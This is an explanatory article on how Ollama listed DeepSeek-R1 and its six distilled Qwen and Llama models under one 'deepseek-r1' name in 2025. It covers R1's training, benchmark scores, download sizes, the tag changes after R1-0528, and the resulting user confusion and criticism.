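# Ollama and the naming of DeepSeek-R1's distilled models in early 2025

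## What did DeepSeek release in January 2025, and how did the small models differ from R1?

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 scored about as well as o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models alongside it. These were existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta, which DeepSeek had trained further on text it produced with R1. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, listed R1 and all six small models under the single name "deepseek-r1", and its default command downloaded one of the small ones.

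A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion of them. R1 and its six companions are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them without DeepSeek's servers. Open source in the strict sense also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that information.

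Ollama downloads an open-weight model and runs it with one command. Jeff Morgan and Michael Chiang founded it after selling a tool called Kitematic to the software company Docker, and 8.9 million developers were using it each month by July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*.

### Full R1

The full R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Many of its layers contain parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks only a few of them for each token. This design comes from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general model that DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and released in December 2024.

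What DeepSeek added was mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts at a task and training favours the attempts that succeed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the procedure. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the model writes 16 attempts and a simple program checks each one. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, with a separate reward for correct formatting. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

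$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. The model is never shown how to solve the problem. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore formatting, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

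DeepSeek first applied this method to V3-Base with no other preparation. On AIME 2024, a hard American competition for high-school students, the resulting model (R1-Zero) climbed from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples:

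1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable worked solutions.
2. It ran a first round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 800,000 good answers and fine-tuned V3-Base on those.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000 in computing time, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The estimate excludes the cost of training V3-Base.

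### The six distilled models

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing models on the 800,000 answers from step 3, going through the set two or three times. In this "supervised" fine-tuning, the model receives a question with a finished answer, and training makes each successive token of that answer more probable, so the small models learned to imitate worked solutions. They had no reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek's researchers thought one could improve them substantially, but left it to others because they wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

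The exact count was 804,745 samples. Of these, 395,285 covered mathematics, 211,129 covered code, and 177,812 covered general tasks such as writing and translation. The rest were 10,395 logic puzzles and 10,124 questions in science and related subjects. "Distilled from R1" is a slightly loose description, because the reasoning answers came from the unfinished R1 that existed after step 2, and many of the general samples came from material DeepSeek had already prepared for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek kept only the correct reasoning answers. Its model card, the page that accompanies the download, more accurately describes the samples as "curated with DeepSeek-R1".

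Each of the six models kept the architecture of its base model, the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek started from, and none contains any part of R1. All six are "dense", meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Their names include the base model's family, so DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. The two smallest Qwen models started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, while the 70B Llama started from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek released the whole family under its own MIT licence. On release day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, wondered whether that was compatible with Meta's licence for Llama.

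Distillation took little compute and worked better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model made from the same base.

### How the scores compare

The table gives the *DeepSeek-R1* paper's figures for the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. LiveCodeBench consists of recent problems from programming contests.

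| DeepSeek's name | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (full R1) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
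| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

*Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues. That version has the same four scores for full R1.

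MATH-500 understates how far the 7B model falls behind full R1, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. The 7B model trails by 4.5 points on MATH-500, but by 22 on GPQA Diamond and 28 on LiveCodeBench. This is partly because MATH-500 was too easy to separate these models. Full R1 missed only 2.7% of the problems, which left it almost no room to score higher, while the 7B model missed 7.2%, more than two and a half times as many. On AIME, a harder mathematics test, the 7B model trails by 24 points, so difficulty matters at least as much as subject.

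Subject also seems to matter. Half the distillation samples were mathematics, and barely one in eighty was science. Chemistry questions require facts as well as method, but a small model has less room to store facts, and worked algebra solutions would supply few of them. The 1.5B model scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A shortage of samples cannot explain the gap in coding, since code made up a quarter of the set. The base model may be part of the reason for that gap. The 7B Qwen, which started from a mathematics specialist, scores five points higher than the 8B Llama on AIME but two points lower on LiveCodeBench. These explanations are inferences, because DeepSeek ran no experiment to separate the causes.

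The missing reinforcement learning is a tempting culprit, but DeepSeek's own figures point elsewhere. Between steps 3 and 4 of R1's training there existed a version that DeepSeek calls R1-Dev3, which was V3-Base after fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples. It had received essentially the same treatment as the distilled models, on a far larger base. R1-Dev3 scored 78.1 on AIME, 95.4 on MATH-500, 71.2 on GPQA Diamond and 64.6 on LiveCodeBench, within two points of the finished R1 every time. On these four tests, then, most of the distance between R1 and the small models must come from the base model. (A weaker model might still have gained more from reinforcement learning than R1-Dev3 did, as DeepSeek's researchers expected.)

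The last round of reinforcement learning improved R1's answers to open-ended requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges which of two answers is better, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek published no AlpacaEval score for the six distilled models, and no results on software engineering, long documents or factual knowledge. It gave only their results on the four tests in the table and a rating on the programming site Codeforces. Of these omissions, leaving out factual knowledge probably does the most to make the distilled models look better than they are. Even full R1 got only 30.1% right on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and a 7B model would probably do much worse. People who used a small model to look things up, as many do with chatbots, were relying on an ability for which DeepSeek had published no results.

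DeepSeek also conceded that its filtering of training data could miss reworded test questions, so scores on tests published before 2024 may be somewhat inflated.

All these scores are now out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured DeepSeek's later V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA Diamond. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the proprietary frontier.

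### Why most people could run only the small ones

A computer needs enough memory to hold a model's parameters, and in January 2025 this decided who could run what. The original download of full R1 is more than 650 GB, or about eight bits for each parameter. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. Ollama's library lists the full model at 404 GB (the listing is for R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update, which has the same number of parameters). With eight bits to the byte, that comes to

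$$\frac{404 \times 10^9 \times 8}{671 \times 10^9} \approx 4.8 \text{ bits per parameter.}$$

Ollama's page for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and file size as R1, lists the format as Q4_K_M. This format stores most parameters at roughly four bits and some at higher precision.

Even after that compression, the 404 GB file is far too large for a home computer's memory. R1's mixture-of-experts design uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, which would fill about 22 GB, but the next token may use different experts. The whole file therefore has to be in memory, or the program must keep fetching pieces from disk, which is very slow. DeepSeek's own example for running the unquantized model uses 16 Nvidia H800 data-centre chips across two machines.

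At 4.8 bits each, seven billion parameters take up about 4.2 GB. Ollama's file for the 7B model is 4.7 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The other distilled models from January range from 1.1 GB for the 1.5B to 43 GB for the 70B. Willison had a computer with 64 GB of memory, much more than usual, and estimated that it could run models of up to about 50 GB, so he could not run the full R1. He ran the 8B Llama on the day of the release, from a file of about 8.5 GB, and a compressed copy of the 70B a day later.

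## What did users get when they typed "ollama run deepseek-r1"?

In early 2025 the command `ollama run deepseek-r1` fetched the 7B distilled Qwen model, a 4.7 GB download. Later that year Ollama switched the command to a newer distilled model of 5.2 GB. Users had to type `ollama run deepseek-r1:671b` to get full R1.

### How Ollama finds a model

An Ollama model name takes the form `model:tag`, according to the company's *API* documentation. The tag selects a version of the model, such as "14b" in `deepseek-r1:14b`. The program defaults to the tag "latest" if the user types none, and to Ollama's own library if the user gives no other location. The command `ollama run deepseek-r1` is therefore short for `ollama run registry.ollama.ai/library/deepseek-r1:latest`.

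The "latest" tag marks the version of a model that Ollama has chosen as the default, which is not necessarily the newest or the largest. The default is often a small version. For Meta's Llama 3.1, Ollama made the 8B version the default, a 4.7 GB download, and gave a separate command for the 405B version, which was 231 GB. R1's first default was also 4.7 GB. A small default is practical because most people who try the command can run the model it downloads.

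A tag is a label that Ollama can move from one file to another, and several tags can point to the same file. After the R1-0528 update, for example, the tags "latest", "8b" and "8b-0528-qwen3-q4_K_M" all led to the same 5.2 GB download. The longest tag gives the file's parameter count (eight billion), version (28 May), base model (Qwen3) and quantization (Q4_K_M). The library held 35 tags for deepseek-r1, but the main page showed only "latest" and seven short tags that give just a size.

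When a tag moves, Ollama keeps using the copy a user has already downloaded until they run `ollama pull deepseek-r1`, which a note on the library page advised after the update. Two people could therefore type the same command on the same day and run different models.

The table matches each short tag with DeepSeek's name for the model. The sizes come from the library page, except the older 8b figure, which comes from a user's list of downloaded models in *programming_ai_aid/Modelfiles/README.md*, a file on a University of Bremen server.

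| Tag | Model before the R1-0528 update | Model after it | Download size |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (default) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 4.7 GB, then 5.2 GB |
| 1.5b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | same | 1.1 GB |
| 7b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | same | 4.7 GB |
| 8b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 4.9 GB, then 5.2 GB |
| 14b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | same | 9.0 GB |
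| 32b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | same | 20 GB |
| 70b | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | same | 43 GB |
| 671b | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 404 GB |

### The launch on 20 January 2025

On the day DeepSeek released R1, a post titled *Official DeepSeek R1 Now on Ollama* (2025) appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It did fairly well, with 234 points according to Makai's *Ollama Hacker News data*.

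A commenter, ipsum2, objected that the title was wrong because Ollama had only the distilled Llama and Qwen models, not full R1. Michael Chiang, Ollama's co-founder, apologised and said that Ollama was still uploading the 671B model and had "needed some extra time to validate it". He later commented that a 4-bit version, which required more than 400 GB of memory, was ready under the tag 671b, and that an 8-bit version was still uploading.

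At launch, Ollama offered only distilled models under the name deepseek-r1, not the model that DeepSeek calls DeepSeek-R1. That model seems to have been added soon afterward, and Chiang's explanation for the delay is plausible, because a 404 GB file takes much longer to upload and test than a 4.7 GB one.

The same commenter added that the naming was "quite confusing too". Chiang asked whether they meant the tags or the specific names of the distilled models. No reply from ipsum2 appears in the thread, and Chiang neither defended the names there nor offered to change them. The complaint could apply to either. DeepSeek's own names for the small models begin with "DeepSeek-R1", which someone could find confusing. Ollama's tags then kept the size but dropped the rest of each name, including "Distill" and "Qwen" or "Llama".

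Further down the thread, someone with a 24 GB graphics card and 192 GB of RAM asked what size of DeepSeek R1 they could run. One reply dealt only with memory. Another explained that the machine could not run "the big R1" in any useful form but could run the distilled models, and listed which were based on Qwen and which on Llama.

Willison published his post on the release before Ollama's versions appeared and later added a note about them. He found it confusing that Ollama offered several different distilled models as "different sizes of their deepseek-r1". His example was the 9 GB model based on Qwen2.5-14B, which users had to request as `deepseek-r1:14b`.

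### The first default

Ollama's README, the introductory page that accompanies its code, contained a table of example models. In version 0.5.8, from early 2025, the table's first two entries were both named "DeepSeek-R1". One had 7B parameters, took up 4.7 GB and was listed with the command `ollama run deepseek-r1`. The other had 671B parameters, took up 404 GB and was listed with `ollama run deepseek-r1:671b`.

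The two rows showed that the default model was far smaller, since the other file is about 86 times as large. But neither "Qwen" nor "distilled" appears in the entry, so readers could not tell that it was a different kind of model. Ollama used the same layout for every family in the table. It suits Llama 3.1, because Meta trained the 8B and 405B versions itself and released them under one name. For R1, it makes a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned look like a smaller version of DeepSeek's own model.

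Another user's copy of the default supports the README's figures. In early 2025, MFDoom uploaded modified versions of the whole set to Ollama's site as *deepseek-r1-tool-calling*, and the "latest" version there was also 4.7 GB. MFDoom kept Ollama's short tags but described the models as "7B Qwen DeepSeek R1" and "8B Llama DeepSeek R1", adding one word to identify each base model.

### How the 8b tag changed models

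DeepSeek released R1-0528 at the end of May 2025, along with one new distilled model based on Qwen3 8B. Ollama added both to its existing deepseek-r1 listing. The update moved the 671b tag to a newer version of the same model and replaced the Llama model under the 8b tag with the Qwen one.

On 31 May, Willison (2025) wrote in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that `ollama pull deepseek-r1:8B` had fetched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a week earlier but now fetched DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, "a completely different base model". He recommended that anyone bothered by this use a more explicit tag, `deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0`.

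Willison later corrected himself, because the 8b tag actually downloaded the 5.2 GB q4_K_M file, not the 8.9 GB q8_0 file he had recommended and run. Both files contain the same model, stored at about 5.1 and 8.7 bits per parameter respectively. He called his mistake "a great illustration of how confusing these names are". He writes about language models for a living and was looking closely at this tag, so his mistake is decent evidence that the short form was hard to interpret. He was wrong only about the quantization, though, and had identified the base model correctly.

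Other records confirm the switch. Before the update, Ollama's *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16* page, which describes the whole family, paired the 8b command with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The user's list from Bremen shows the 8b download at 4.9 GB with the identifier 28f8fd6cdc67. After the update, Ollama listed 8b at 5.2 GB, with the identifier 6995872bfe4c and the architecture "qwen3".

A tutorial or experiment that mentions only "deepseek-r1:8b" could therefore refer to either model, and readers need the download date or the identifier to tell which. The 1.5b, 7b, 14b, 32b and 70b tags remained unambiguous because DeepSeek released no R1-0528 versions at those sizes. They still led to the January models, so the listing now mixed two generations.

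The default also changed. Ollama's updated library page listed the plain command `ollama run deepseek-r1` next to DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The old and new defaults were both Qwen models, so people who never typed a tag would not have received a Llama model.

Ollama seems to have been slow to update its README. A later version, which includes Meta's Llama 4, still listed the default as "DeepSeek-R1", 7B and 4.7 GB. That version also links to any-llm, a tool Mozilla.ai released in July 2025, which suggests the entry was out of date by then.

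### What the library page disclosed

The library page gave much more information than the command. From at least May 2025, Ollama printed DeepSeek's full name for each model directly above its download command. For example, "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B" appeared above `ollama run deepseek-r1:7b`. A heading separated the distilled models from full R1, and a short introduction explained the distillation.

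The licence notes at the bottom also listed the Qwen2.5 and Llama models on which the distilled models were based, with the original licence of each. Ollama did not revise these notes after the R1-0528 update. They still covered an 8B Llama model that users could no longer fetch with a short tag, and they did not mention Qwen3, the base of the new default model.

Someone who worked only in the terminal, the text window where users type commands, saw very little of this. The command `ollama list` prints each model's name, identifier and size, so the Bremen user's 8b entry contained no sign of Llama. A separate command, `ollama show`, gives details of a downloaded model, but the user has to think to run it.

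At the top of the library page, and in search results within the library, Ollama used a one-line description. The version from before the update was:

> DeepSeek's first-generation of reasoning models with comparable performance to OpenAI-o1

Ollama's line also mentioned "six dense models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama and Qwen". This disclosed the distillation, but the line credited the whole group with performance comparable to o1. DeepSeek had made that comparison for R1 itself. In the passages that Willison quoted on release day, DeepSeek introduced the six distilled models in a separate sentence, without the comparison.

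The replacement was less informative. It dropped the words "distilled", "Llama" and "Qwen", and described DeepSeek-R1 as "a family of open reasoning models" whose performance approached that of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek had made this comparison about the updated R1 when it announced R1-0528. Ollama applied it to the whole family, including the January 1.5B model, which scored little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. The same line was still at the top of Ollama's *deepseek-r1:7b* page in March 2026, although DeepSeek had never updated the 7B model.

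### The same models under longer names

Ollama's program can also download models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Willison had fetched the 8B Llama this way on release day:

`ollama run hf.co/unsloth/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-GGUF:Q8_0`

This name gives the website, the company that converted the file (Unsloth), DeepSeek's full name for the model, the file format (GGUF) and the quantization. DeepSeek had used the full name in its own *DeepSeek-R1* collection on Hugging Face, and Unsloth kept it. The program accepted the long name, so the short names in Ollama's library were a choice. They were easier to remember than the Hugging Face command, and newcomers could use them without knowing what GGUF and Q8_0 mean.

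Other programs made similar choices. Cortex, which also runs models locally, used the same short names as Ollama, such as `deepseek-r1:7b`, and listed DeepSeek's full names in a table on its *DeepSeek-R1* page. LM Studio, a competitor with a graphical interface, grouped the small models under "deepseek-r1", but the description on its *DeepSeek-R1* page began with the words "Distilled version". In that description, LM Studio mistakenly attributed its Llama versions to R1-0528, although the only distilled model DeepSeek released with that update was the Qwen3 one.

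Ollama's library also had longer model names, such as "dolphin-llama3" for a Llama 3 model that the developer Eric Hartford had fine-tuned. Models that other groups had derived from R1 had separate entries. These included OpenThinker, which its developers trained on data distilled from R1, and DeepScaleR (`ollama run deepscaler`), a further fine-tuned version of the DeepSeek 1.5B Qwen model that Ollama listed as `deepseek-r1:1.5b`. Ollama seems to have followed each developer's branding, listing DeepSeek's distilled models under DeepSeek's best-known name.

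In May 2026, Ollama still listed one deepseek-r1 family from 1.5b to 671b, with 35 tags and the comparison to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had last updated the entry ten months earlier.

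## Did the name mislead people, and who was responsible?

Ollama's short name misled some people. In January 2025 the software company WorkOS published a tutorial that described the default download, the 7B distilled model, as the main R1 model. Nobody seems to have surveyed Ollama's users, so we don't know how many others made the same mistake. DeepSeek contributed to the confusion by starting the names of its small models with "DeepSeek-R1". Ollama made it worse by dropping the rest of each name and listing the models as sizes of R1.

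### Documented mistakes

grinich posted the WorkOS tutorial, *How to run DeepSeek R1 locally*, on Hacker News. There, coder543 quoted its explanation of the plain command: "By default, this downloads the main DeepSeek R1 model (which is large)." The tutorial's author then advised anyone who wanted a distilled variant, such as the 1.5B, 7B or 14B, to specify its tag. coder543 pointed out that the default was itself the 7B model, and that anyone who found it large would be shocked by the 671B model.

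The tutorial's author knew about the distilled models and the tags that selected them, but took the name without a tag to mean full R1. That was a natural assumption, since DeepSeek calls the full model "DeepSeek-R1", with no suffix. Someone who followed the instructions would have downloaded a 4.7 GB file and believed they were testing R1. They might not have suspected a problem from the file's size, because 4.7 GB is large for ordinary software.

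One misunderstanding on launch day came from benchmark scores, not Ollama's naming. In *Official DeepSeek R1 Now on Ollama*, huydotnet concluded from the benchmarks in DeepSeek's paper that, on a MacBook with 8 to 16 GB of memory, "even the 1.5b and 7b models are outperforming Claude 3.5 Sonnet", a leading Anthropic model at the time. This person knew that the models were small but read too much into their high mathematics scores. Another commenter, csomar, replied that the small models quickly failed at complex reasoning.

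csomar also ran `deepseek-r1:32b` on a three-year-old laptop and posted its answer next to one from OpenAI's o1. The task was to write a function that adds two numbers, which is far too easy to reveal much about either model. csomar clearly knew that the models came in different sizes, so this isn't a clear case of confusion. But the comment gave only the Ollama command, and a reader who didn't know what the tag meant could easily have taken it for a comparison between R1 and o1.

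In the discussion of the WorkOS tutorial, lxe wrote that the amount of confusion online seemed "surprisingly high", an impression several others in the thread shared. Some of the people correcting the record also got details wrong. drillsteps5 thought Ollama offered two distilled models, but there were six. jascha_eng gave the base models as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2, although DeepSeek had used Qwen2.5 and, for the 8B model, Llama 3.1. jascha_eng also argued that even Ollama's 671B version was not the real R1, because it stored each parameter in four bits. That goes too far, because the 671B file, unlike the 7B file, is still a copy of DeepSeek's own model.

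Full R1 could run at home on expensive hardware. Commenters described a machine with two AMD server processors and 768 GB of memory that cost about $6,000 and produced six to eight tokens per second. At seven tokens per second, a 5,000-token answer takes about 12 minutes. Anyone who thought the laptop version was R1 would have badly underestimated the hardware R1 needed.

### The critics' case

In the thread, kristjansson thought the distilled models were good improvements on their base models, at least on reasoning benchmarks, but objected to presenting them as versions of one model because this "masks the underlying differences and contributions of the base models". Hizonner similarly called the distilled models "pretty good" but "more Qwen than R1".

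Measured by the amount of training, the distilled models based on Qwen2.5 were mostly Alibaba's work. According to Ollama's catalogue, Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained them on about 800,000 samples. Even if every sample were 10,000 tokens long, that would come to only 8 billion tokens, about 2,000 times fewer. The comparison understates DeepSeek's contribution, because the models learned to reason at length during this small final stage. Still, a user who got a good answer from `deepseek-r1` would naturally credit DeepSeek and have no reason to think of Alibaba.

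Another complaint, made by the blogger Zetaphor, is that the shared name damaged DeepSeek's reputation. In the Sleeping Robots essay *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama* (April 2026), Zetaphor described "a flood of social media posts" by people who claimed to be running DeepSeek-R1 on consumer hardware and then wondered why it performed poorly. The essay also attacks Ollama on other grounds, including its failure to credit llama.cpp, the software it relied on to run models.

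The mechanism is believable, but Zetaphor offered no examples of the posts and no measure of the damage. Disappointed users might have been seeing the limits of a small model, a short context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), or both. In the WorkOS discussion, paradite warned that Ollama's default window was only about 2,000 tokens. This was too short for coding, and reasoning models fill the window quickly because they write so much before answering. The name could also have improved R1's reputation, since people who believed that a 4.7 GB file was the whole model might have found it astonishingly efficient.

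Zetaphor's best-supported point is that Ollama left the word "Distill" out of its commands. DeepSeek had put "R1-Distill" in the names of the six distilled models it released in January, and Hugging Face listed them that way. But Zetaphor overstated the point by writing that Ollama's library listed the models "simply" as DeepSeek-R1, since the library page printed DeepSeek's full names above the commands. The essay also says the default model behaves "nothing like the real model". That is too strong for a model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, although the small models were far behind R1 on harder tests.

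### DeepSeek's share of the blame

Some of the criticism aimed at Ollama applies to DeepSeek. In the WorkOS thread, vunderba was annoyed that the models on Ollama had names starting with "DeepSeek-R1", because it was "confusing a lot of people". But DeepSeek chose that prefix. A user who saw the full name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would still have needed to know what "distill" meant to understand that it was a Qwen model.

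DeepSeek's naming became less clear in May 2025, when the company called its new small model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, without the word "Distill". Ollama's default command fetched this model when Zetaphor wrote the essay, so in this case Ollama had removed "Qwen3" from the name, but DeepSeek itself had left out "Distill".

Willison complained that month that "terrible naming of models" had spread to Chinese AI companies. He then wrote that "the new R1 comes in two sizes", although the smaller was the Qwen3 model. He had called the same usage by Ollama confusing in January, which suggests that DeepSeek's own names easily lead people to describe the distilled models as sizes of R1.

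DeepSeek, however, did more than Ollama to keep the models apart. In its model card, DeepSeek compared full R1 with OpenAI's o1 but claimed only that the 32B distilled model outperformed the smaller o1-mini. Ollama's one-line description applied the o1 comparison to the whole group. DeepSeek's January names also included "Distill" and the base model, both of which Ollama's short name left out. In April 2025, a Hacker News commenter objected to a developer who had given a fine-tuned model a new name and mentioned its origins only at the bottom of the page, and cited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as an example of how to do it properly.

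### Was Ollama following its usual practice?

Fine-tuned models often carry the name of whoever fine-tuned them. Ollama's catalogue has many examples, including a fine-tuned Mistral model listed as "openhermes" and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B listed as "dolphin3". The closest precedent for R1 is probably "zephyr", a single entry for fine-tuned versions of two different models, Mistral and Mixtral, with the tags 7b and 141b. Ollama last updated that entry in about 2024, so it was already using a shared listing before DeepSeek-R1.

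But everything under "zephyr" is a fine-tuned model, so `zephyr:7b` and `zephyr:141b` are the same kind of model, even if their base models differ. The size tags under deepseek-r1 are misleading because that entry combines the original R1 with models trained to imitate it. `deepseek-r1:671b` is R1 itself, while `deepseek-r1:7b` is an Alibaba model trained further on R1's output.

Ollama gave OpenThinker and DeepScaleR, which are also derived from R1, their own entries instead of listing them as versions of R1. Its description of DeepScaleR even uses almost DeepSeek's full name for the model DeepScaleR was made from, "Deepseek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B", but the catalogue lists that model as `deepseek-r1:1.5b`.

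DeepSeek branded its own distilled models R1, while other groups gave theirs new names. This is a reasonable defence of using DeepSeek's brand, but it does not explain why Ollama put all the models in one entry, because Ollama often lists a single company's models separately. Meta's Llama 3.2 has one entry for its text models, "llama3.2", and another for its vision models, "llama3.2-vision". Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning also have separate entries. An entry called "deepseek-r1-distill" would have been consistent with this practice.

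If "deepseek-r1" had contained only full R1, the plain command would have started a 404 GB download, useless to nearly everyone who typed it, and newcomers would have had to find the distilled models in a separate entry. This is probably the best practical argument for Ollama's combined entry. But Ollama accepted the same drawback with DeepSeek-V3, whose entry offers only the 671B size.

Also in Ollama's defense, the library page disclosed the full names. kristjansson acknowledged this but still found the listing "seriously misleading". lherron objected that users had to open individual model pages to learn that a model was distilled. Disclosure on a web page does little to help someone who copies a command from a tutorial. The WorkOS author knew about the distilled variants and still got the default wrong.

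Other companies also used the short name. In the WorkOS thread, drillsteps5 blamed LM Studio as well, and lxe blamed Groq, a company that hosts models on its own chips. LM Studio's *DeepSeek-R1* page labels the whole group of models as distilled, and the largest needs up to 40 GB of memory. The group therefore does not include full R1, so users can't mistake a small model for another size of a full model in the same list. However, the page's performance chart is a problem because it shows the scores of "the full sized DeepSeek-R1 model", which the page does not offer.

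NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page shows that a distributor could keep the long name, and its first line describes the model as a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B. A full name prevents the main misunderstanding, but not every error about what distillation does. The same page gives the architecture as a "Distilled version of Mixture of Experts", although the 8B Llama is a dense model with no experts.

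### Ollama's motives and its response

Zetaphor wrote that Ollama "knew the difference and chose to obscure it". The library page explains the difference, which suggests that Ollama knew about it but weakens the claim that the company chose to obscure it.

Zetaphor suggested that Ollama's motive was downloads, since "DeepSeek-R1" presumably attracts more of them than "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B". This is an inference, and the essay cites no statement or internal document from Ollama. It's plausible, because Ollama is a venture-funded company and R1 was famous. But Ollama's habit of using short family names with a size tag would have produced the same name anyway. The Zephyr entry makes habit the more likely explanation, though both motives could easily have played a part.

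NobodyWho, a competitor that makes a library for running models offline, proposed another explanation. In *Notes on "Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama"*, it traced the naming problem to Ollama's decision to operate its own model catalogue, which it called "a clear play for vendor lock-in". Running a catalogue let Ollama rename models but gave it no reason to leave out "Distill", because a longer name in the same catalogue would have tied users to Ollama just as well.

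According to Sleeping Robots, users opened two issues on GitHub, where Ollama's developers handle bug reports and requests, to ask for the models to be separated. Ollama closed both, numbers 8557 and 8698, as duplicates without fixing the problem. Closing an issue as a duplicate normally means that an earlier one covers the same subject, so it isn't a reasoned refusal. But the models were still in one entry in May 2026, more than a year later.

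Ollama's co-founder Michael Chiang had another opportunity to respond in August 2025, when the company launched Turbo, a paid service that runs models on remote hardware. In the Hacker News discussion, the user satvikpendem complained that Ollama gave distilled models "the name of the actual one, such as DeepSeek". Chiang answered criticism of how open the company was and how it planned to make money. He wrote that Ollama wanted to be "opinionated on the design" in some areas, but those replies did not mention the DeepSeek names. He came closest to discussing them on launch day, when he asked a critic which names they meant.

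### The Llama licence

The names of the two Llama models, the 8B and the 70B, also raise a legal question. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets people do almost anything with the work if they keep the copyright notice. Willison had doubts about applying this licence to the Llama models but thought it might be fine for the Qwen ones, which Alibaba had released under the similarly permissive Apache licence. He also noticed that DeepSeek's licence files carried a 2023 copyright date, and suggested that the company take more care when copying them in.

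Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who uses Llama to create or fine-tune a model, and then distributes that model, to "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". In the discussion that naomiclarkson started, a commenter quoted this clause and concluded that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B broke it, because "Llama" comes near the end. NVIDIA's Llama-3_1-Nemotron-Ultra-253B-v1 would comply. The commenter was not giving a formal legal opinion, but the wording is clear, and DeepSeek's two Llama names don't seem to satisfy it.

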